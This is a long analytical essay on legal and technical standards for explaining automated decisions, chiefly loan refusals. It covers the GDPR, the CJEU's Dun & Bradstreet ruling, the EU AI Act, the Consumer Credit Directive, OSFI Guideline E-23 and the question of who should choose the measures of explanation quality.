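The Uber case raised no such doubt, because nobody had reviewed the decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, confirms that its Dutch counterpart fined the company €824,990,000. A French human rights group had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently closed accounts for low customer ratings. Drivers cannot earn money on the platform without an account, so the decisions affected them significantly.

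The decision, dated 17 August 2026, imposed the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber plans to appeal. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The Next Web dates the conduct to between 2020 and 2022, while PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates its start to 2018.

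PPC Land also reports a separate finding that Uber did not properly tell drivers how the automated decisions worked. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The published accounts do not break down the new fine by violation, but its size gives companies a strong reason to put a person in the process. A company that gave that person a genuine role could avoid Article 22, and with it much of the duty to explain, without improving its explanations.

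Britain has kept a version of this rule but now permits significant automated decisions by default. According to Rijo, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They require the organisation to provide safeguards, and they set stricter limits when a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore use a model alone to refuse the applicant, without first finding an exception. The safeguards after a refusal are similar to those in the EU, but British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's recent rulings on what an explanation must contain.

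### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's fullest account of what an explanation must contain came from a dispute in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because the details were a trade secret. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received equal weight, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

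CK had a final judgment in her favour but still no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, rejected her application because it held that the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment. She went to court again, and this time the court noticed a more serious problem, that the agency's information appeared to be false. The agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the operator had relied on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

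The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell CK. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation's accuracy. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

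In CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the purpose of an explanation determines what it must contain. People have a right to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this test. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must also be able to understand how the company used their data.

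The ruling combines several standards that researchers measure separately. A company that describes principles it did not apply fails on faithfulness, and one that sends a formula fails on intelligibility. The judgment does not specify how to measure either. A judge deciding whether an explanation is intelligible will probably read it and form an impression, which is close to a plausibility rating by one highly educated person. In experiments, people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether they could predict what a system would do. A court could get better evidence by having ordinary customers read the explanation and answer questions about it, but the judgment does not require this.

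### Telling people what would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, and it gives lenders a good reason to use such explanations. But the suggestion is not a general rule, because the CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in CK's case.

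The lender could explain the refused loan by writing that it would have approved the application if card use had been low. That statement would still be true if the credit bureau had mixed up the applicant's file with a stranger's, because the model would have approved the mixed-up file with that one change. The applicant might spend a year paying down the cards, when correcting the file would have led to approval at once. A counterfactual that removed the stranger's missed payment and inquiries would have exposed the error. The CJEU's remark does not specify which of these changes the lender has to mention.

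The GDPR partly covers this gap with a separate right. The CJEU noted that another part of Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their own data and check it for mistakes. Applicants would find the stranger's missed payment if they asked for the whole file, but they may see no reason to ask if they have read only the letter.

The right to check the data does not let anyone check the explanation. CK could confirm that the agency had her correct date of birth, but not that it had affected her score as the agency described. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to allow that second check. The CJEU said that if the Vienna court confirms that the favourable result the agency sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency must explain the difference. That helps CK because she had evidence of a contradiction. Someone who receives a false but consistent explanation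 has to rely on a court or on the data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from the company.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance the interests in every case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

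The lender could have a real interest in secrecy, because its cut-off and the points for each factor might help competitors or help applicants present their finances misleadingly. Under the ruling, it could show the authority the complete model and ask to send the applicant only a short explanation. The authority could then check that explanation against the model, which the applicant could not do. The procedure is therefore useful even when the lender is allowed to keep the model secret, provided that the authority has the time and expertise to run it.

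The procedure starts only when someone complains, and it can be slow. More than five years passed between the judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and her case then had to return to Vienna. The procedure can go faster now that the law is clearer. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

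The GDPR's right to an explanation is weakest when a loan officer actually weighs an automated score, because the decision is then not solely automated. Two newer EU laws cover such cases.

EU countries had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and request a review. These are the most useful of the European rights for loan applicants, who can go directly to the lender without having to prove how much the officer relied on the model. A lender that buys its scores will have to get enough information from its supplier to explain the logic behind them.

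Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems in a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, this might mean telling the applicant that a model estimated an 82% chance of default, that the lender refuses anyone above about 12%, and that an officer confirmed the refusal.

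Feature attributions and counterfactuals do not normally include the system's role in the decision, yet an applicant may need to know it to decide whom to persuade. A letter about unusual circumstances might help if the officer has discretion, but if the officer only forwards the model's result, the applicant would do better to dispute the data. But, as with the GDPR, the lender itself describes the officer's role, and it may not know how much its officers depend on the score.

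It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers written before the Act was amended, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that it moved the obligations for listed high-risk systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. But according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86 is in the ninth.

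On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026. A lender could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them. Until then, the applicant can rely more safely on the Consumer Credit Directive or the GDPR.

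### Explanation methods matched against the AI Act

Once Article 86 applies, lenders will want to know which explanation methods satisfy it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) translates parts of the Act into technical properties and rates ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. It interprets Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and mention few factors. It also gives partial weight to resistance to manipulation. The overall score is the average of the ratings for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and the best possible score is 1.

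| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactual explanations) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the instructions that providers must give to deployers (Articles 13 and 14), at 0.84, and for the technical documentation (Article 11), at 0.76. Methods that explain only single cases, such as DiCE, were unsuitable for the documentation because it has to describe the whole system before anyone uses it.

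These scores come from expert judgement, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that they do not prove compliance. The researchers asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then revised them all after reading the literature. They did not run the methods on a model or show the explanations to anyone who had received a decision. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but this did not test the ratings themselves.

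SHAP leads largely because it was rated 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, which is hard to accept after the experiments in which its attributions failed to predict what the model would do. With a 3, its overall score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors and level with DiCE. The scores also leave out whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, which the CJEU made the main purpose of the right to an explanation under the GDPR. The form of explanation the court suggested as suitable was a counterfactual. A lender that chose SHAP because of its score could still give explanations that an EU court would reject.

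### The refusal letter under each law

No court has ruled on the loan in the example, but the American and European tests give different results for some of the letters the lender could send.

| Letter | American notice | Explanation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| "Delinquency and recent inquiries" | Probably passes | Doubtful, because it names data but does not explain how the lender used them |
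| "With low card use, we would have approved the loan" | Probably fails on its own, because it leaves out the delinquency | May pass, given the CJEU's remark about changed data |
| The model's complete formula and the cut-off | Probably fails, because it does not pick out the principal reasons | Fails, because it is neither concise nor intelligible |
| "Lack of employment stability" | Fails, because the model did not use it | Fails, because the lender did not apply it |

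A two-sentence letter combining the first two rows would have the best chance of satisfying both laws. The Consumer Credit Directive would also require the lender to describe the logic and risks of the automated assessment, and Article 86 would require it to explain the roles of the officer and the model.

Neither test requires the lender to find out whether applicants understand the letter. A lender can also comply fully and still make bad decisions. It does not have to defend its cut-off or show that recent inquiries predict default, as Górski's proposal for justifications would require. None of the letters in the table would reveal that the model misjudges people who recently moved to the country.

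To find that problem, the lender has to compare its mistakes across groups, which may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that the GDPR normally restricts. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. Even if the lender makes the comparison, these explanation rules do not require it to include the result in an applicant's letter.

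## Who chooses the measure: standards bodies, supervisors, researchers, companies and the people affected

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information" about an automated decision. Before an auditor can check whether a refusal letter provides it, somebody has to define "meaningful" as a test that the letter can pass or fail.

Suppose the lender tests two letters on 300 past applicants, of whom 200 are long-term residents and 100 recently moved to the country. One letter gives only the applicant's "credit profile" as the reason. The other lists the delinquency and the inquiries, and adds that the lender would have approved the loan if card use had been low.

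| Possible test of "meaningful" | "Credit profile" letter | Letter with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Readers rate its clarity at 5 or more out of 7 on average | 5.6 (passes) | 4.8 (fails) |
| At least 70% of readers can name a change that would have led to approval | 9% (fails) | 72% (passes) |
| At least 70% of residents and at least 70% of newcomers can do so | 9% and 9% (fails) | 84% and 48% (fails) |

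Whoever picks the test decides which letter applicants receive. The lender would send the empty letter under the clarity rating, but would have to rewrite both letters under the last test.

### Measurement as governance

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that choosing a measure is a hidden form of governance. Nobody can observe creditworthiness, fairness or the quality of an employee directly, so organisations pick something observable to stand for it. In one example, a company measures the quality of employees by their average salary over three years, and its hiring tool then reproduces existing pay gaps between men and women. People judging a finished system also need observable stand-ins for "fair" and "responsible" before they can test for them.

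Jacobs recommends two checks in particular, content validity and consequential validity. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole concept. A clarity rating doesn't, because it captures only how a letter strikes its readers. Consequential validity, an idea from the educational researcher Samuel Messick, concerns what happens once people start using the measure. If supervisors adopted clarity ratings, lenders would write pleasant letters, and after some years "meaningful" might come to mean pleasant. A certified letter would also be harder for an applicant to challenge. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, calls consequential validity the widest-ranging form of validity because it includes unintended effects on society.

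The law introduced "meaningful" explanations for a purpose, so a measure that defeats that purpose has missed part of the concept. One could object that judging a measure by its effects confuses its accuracy with the benefits of using it. That objection holds for a thermometer, which is accurate whatever people do with the reading, because temperature exists independently of thermometers.

Jacobs's argument applies only when somebody attaches consequences to a measure. Researchers have published hundreds of measures of explanation quality without changing any applicant's refusal letter. But a bank that adopts Shapley shares as its rule decides, without a vote by any legislature, what counts as a main reason in every applicant's case.

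### What the standards bodies have specified

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, held a public workshop and a comment period before publishing its principles for explainable AI. Google (2020) was among those that commented on the draft. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) is the final version.

| Principle | What the system must do | What NIST left open |
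|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for its output or process | Whether they are correct or intelligible |
| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended readers understand | How to test this for different readers |
| Explanation accuracy | Describe correctly how it produced the output | Which measure to use, and how much detail to require |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | How much confidence is enough |

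Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A letter that correctly cites a missed payment as the reason for a decision therefore satisfies the third principle, even if the payment was a stranger's. Only the last principle could prevent a bad decision. Under it, a model trained on data from few recent arrivals would not score them, but the lender would still have to choose how few is too few. NIST intended the principles to guide later work on measurement and attached no numbers to them.

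The main international document is TS 6254, a joint technical specification from two standards organisations, ISO/IEC (2025). It catalogues methods of explanation and the aims of different groups, including the "AI subject", its term for the affected person. A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is enough information to choose that decision, whatever actually affected it. Either counts as an explanation when expressed in a way people can understand.

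For the lender whose language model refused applicants because of a manager's note, a letter citing a genuine missed payment could still be a justification, and so an explanation under the draft's definition. The same letter would fail NIST's third principle. The two documents therefore differ on whether an explanation has to be faithful.

The IEEE, an association of engineers, has published a standard that comes closer to something an auditor can check. IEEE 7001-2021 defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A buyer can specify a level and a tester can verify it, but someone still has to decide which level a loan model needs.

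More exact definitions have the same difficulty. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and draws on three of them for its own. It defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. To apply this to the loan, someone has to decide whether the target group is applicants or loan officers, and whether the goal is to contest the refusal or to do better next time. Leue and colleagues also conclude that the definition should include correctness.

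European standards will have more legal force than any of these. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023, but the set was still not ready when the EU delayed parts of the Act in July 2026. The drafters have little to work from, because the Act is too abstract to yield specific metrics, according to an analysis by Walke and colleagues that Leue and colleagues cite.

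Finished standards would not determine what a refused applicant must be told, either. They support the Act's rules on how companies build and supply high-risk systems, which do not include the right to an explanation.

### What the supervisors leave to the banks

Financial supervisors have direct power over banks and insurers, but they have not named a measure either. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all models, with or without AI. OSFI expects each institution to set its own explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and potential impact on customers. Reviewers who did not develop the model then assess whether it is explainable enough for its intended use. These reviewers may work for the same institution, which can approve a model with known weaknesses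 if it has other controls in place.

Under OSFI's guideline, a bank could document that its loan model needs only a list of leading factors, and have its own reviewers confirm that the model provides one. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) told readers that banks and insurers had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions, which is more than the guideline asks. During the consultation, respondents asked for more guidance on explainability and a three-year transition. OSFI added guidance throughout the guideline and delayed the starting date, but by less than they wanted. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

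The guideline's definitions also show whom it is meant to protect. "Model risk" is the risk of adverse financial impact, for example through losses or a damaged reputation. A "model stakeholder" is someone involved in developing, using or governing the model. The refused applicant is not a stakeholder in this sense, although customer impact is one factor in a model's risk rating. This is reasonable for an office whose job is to keep banks sound, but it means a bank could call a model "appropriately explainable" because its own staff can follow it.

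Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found a similar gap in the guidelines they reviewed from five countries, none of which explicitly covered a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. Official bodies also disagree on what explainability is. American regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's definition requires that affected people can understand how the system reached an outcome. The lender's complete formula would satisfy the American definition but not the OECD's. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that explainability is a matter of degree and that the acceptable level depends on who is assessing it.

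They also propose that a supervisor could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and be ready to shut it down quickly. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the categories of risk the models cover or set a minimum for the capital they calculate.

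The proposal makes sense for a bank's internal risk calculations, where the bank's owners and creditors bear most of the consequences. It is harder to defend for loan refusals. Suppose an opaque model cuts the average cost of mistakes from $59 to $50 per applicant, which saves the lender $900,000 on 100,000 applications. Some good borrowers would also get loans they would otherwise have been refused. But an applicant whose file wrongly included a stranger's debts would no longer get the letter explaining the refusal, which might have revealed the mistake. The monitoring would be unlikely to find it, because the model would be working normally. Even with a supervisor's waiver, the lender would still be bound by the laws that require it to give reasons.

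### Too many properties to choose from

Researchers have proposed far more measures than anyone can use. In spring 2025, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of which overlapped or were synonyms. Speith recommended that evaluators first specify what they are measuring, since understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding a model are different things.

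Nauta and colleagues' *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023) groups the qualities of a good explanation into twelve properties.

| Property | Question about the refusal letter |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Would identical files produce identical letters? |
| Continuity | Would similar files produce similar letters? |
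| Contrastivity | Does it show why the lender refused instead of approving? |
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the factors it names? |
| Compactness | Is it short? |
| Composition | Is it well organised? |
| Confidence | Does it state how certain the model was? |
| Context | Does it suit this reader's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? |
| Controllability | Can the reader ask for something different? |

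The empty "credit profile" letter does well on consistency, continuity and compactness, and perhaps on coherence. A lender free to choose among the twelve could therefore report several good scores. Nauta and colleagues also reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced a method and counted how the researchers had tested their own work. One in three papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right, and one in five tested the method with users.

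Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that the Dagstuhl participants proposed checking an explanation's technical validity before running any user study. Evaluators would test its fidelity, the participants' word for faithfulness, and its stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. This order is sensible because a study of how well people use a false explanation reveals little about how a true one would help them. But someone still has to choose a measure of fidelity and decide which cases count as similar.

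Not everyone at the seminar thought an explanation had to be faithful to the model. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. This resembles the justification in ISO/IEC's draft. Clark would test whether the facts are correct, whether the reasoning is accurate, whether the user can follow it and whether it helps the user predict other answers. A developer who wants to correct a model's mistaken beliefs could learn a lot from such an argument, but like a justification, it might not show a refused applicant how the model reached its decision.

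For audits, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity, stability, how many cases the explanations cover and whether the auditor understands the system. They also recommend asking auditors how much they trust the system. This is an odd measure because an auditor's job is to find reasons not to trust it. They don't settle who the auditor should be, but suggest accredited watchdogs, regulators or any interested person who is objective enough.

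### When the supplier holds the evidence

A lender that buys its scores must explain its decisions but may be unable to reconstruct them. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human steps, often controlled by different companies. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but their logs often omit the model version, the instructions the model received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds that shaped the result.

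Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in March, the supplier updates its model in May, and the applicant asks for an explanation in June. The lender runs the file again and gets −2.5 instead of 1.5, because the new version adds no points for a short history with high card use. An explanation of the June result could be perfectly faithful, but it would describe a model that would have approved the loan.

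Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do when it can't fully inspect a supplier's model. The first three rows come from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' review and the last from OSFI's guideline.

| Authority | What it expects of the bank |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Treat a model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose |
| United States (2011 guidance) | Rely more on changing the inputs and on comparisons with other models |
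| Japan | Validate the model with the best information available |
| Canada (from May 2027) | Rate the model's risk separately and include it in the bank's own system of reviews |

The strict rule gives suppliers a reason to disclose more, but it could also exclude most large language models, since firms that use them generally don't know how the developers trained them. The American approach is workable, especially for models with few factors. With four factors, there are only 16 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values, so a lender could work out every Shapley share and counterfactual in the example from 16 runs of the supplier's model. With 40 factors, there are more than a trillion combinations, so the lender would have to take a sample.

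Those runs explain the March refusal only if the March version still exists. OSFI expects institutions to record each significant model's version and deployment date, and to keep retired models for a set period. If the model comes from a supplier, the lender would probably have to require this in the contract. *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*, a legal commentary, warns that the guideline will complicate contracts between Canadian institutions and their service providers. A small lender negotiating with a large supplier may have to accept whatever records the supplier offers. The supplier then effectively decides which explanations are possible, although many of the laws on explanation give it no duty to the applicant.

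### How affected people have had a say

Affected people have had the most influence through complaints. A customer who was refused a €10 phone contract brought the case that led to the EU's leading judgment on what an explanation must contain, and a complaint on behalf of drivers led to the fine against Uber. Both cases took years and began only after the harm was done. Stumpf and colleagues note that affected people usually have no part in audits either, because they often don't know that a system has harmed them or can't afford to challenge its assessment.

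Consultation can come earlier, as it did in Amsterdam, where benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some of the model's inputs but not to abandon the project. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan argue that public agencies should seek such input whenever they turn a vague word like "appropriate" into a fixed number, or decide whether wrongly flagging people is worse than missing them. Agencies can invite written comments, alternate expert review with public feedback, or design the system together with the people it will affect.

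One of their examples is EVAAS, a tool that rates American teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One teacher's rating rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year. Parents and teachers would have had good reason to question that measure before anyone used it to decide whom to fire. But when an agency buys such a tool, the vendor may already have decided what it measures, and the public never sees that there was a choice. A private lender has no general duty to consult anyone.

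Standards bodies are open to comments in principle, but a person has to know that a draft exists and why it matters. Reading the finished ISO/IEC specification also costs 204 Swiss francs, according to ISO/IEC's page, although the "AI subject" is one of the groups it covers.

Software teams often consult only one another. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for writing explainability requirements, which tell developers what a system must explain. They drew on earlier research and interviews with three developers, then had 20 practitioners rank the candidate properties. Six requirements engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with a tool based on the guideline, and 18 developers found these requirements about as good as those written by hand. None of these steps tested whether the resulting explanations helped anyone.

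Obaidi and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about simply asking users what they need. People tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they don't think about the drawbacks, and their answers about imagined situations may not match what they would really do. This is a good argument against relying on a survey of preferences, but it doesn't justify leaving affected people out, since evaluators can watch what people do with an explanation instead.

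### Who has the better claim

Experts have the strongest claim to decide whether a measure works. They can show that clarity ratings fail to predict whether readers can use a letter, or that a test of faithfulness gives scrambled explanations high scores. But their record is uneven. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) concludes that many measures of AI ethics principles do not consistently or accurately capture the qualities they are supposed to assess. Experiments also cannot establish that it is enough for 70% of readers to understand a letter, or that newcomers need a separate pass mark. If raising the figure from 72% to 80% cost the lender $3 a letter, someone would have to decide whether it is worth $300 for eight more applicants in every hundred to understand their refusal.

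An elected legislature has the best claim to make that trade, because it answers to applicants as well as lenders. Legislators seldom set such numbers, partly because loans and diagnoses may need different ones. They leave the work to unelected supervisors and standards bodies. This delegation is easier to accept when the body publishes the measure and its reasons, so that a court or the legislature can overrule it. If a supervisor lets each bank set its own requirement and keeps the results confidential, outsiders have no published measure to overrule.

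The lender has a claim to choose the measure because it pays if a letter is false and knows its own systems better than outsiders do. That is a good reason to make the lender carry out and pay for the measurements, but a poor one for letting it choose the pass mark, because a lender worried about lawsuits will prefer letters that give applicants little to dispute. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar criticism of AI oversight in general, arguing that the measurements come from the same ecosystem as the models they are supposed to check.

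Applicants are affected by the decision, and they know what they wanted to use the letter for. But they can't tell from reading it whether it gives the actual reasons for the decision, and their needs differ. Someone whose file wrongly includes a stranger's debts needs the letter to reveal the error, while someone with an accurate file may only want to know how to qualify next year. Future borrowers are also affected, since they may pay for better letters through higher interest rates.

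A test could take these interests into account without asking anyone which letter they prefer. The lender could give past applicants practice files, some containing another person's missed payment, and count how many people find the mistake with each letter. Other applicants could get accurate files and try to work out what would lead to approval. Researchers could check whether success in the exercise predicts success with real files, and a public authority could set the pass marks. Past applicants would also need a say in choosing the tasks, because a lender that chose them alone could pick tasks its letters already pass.
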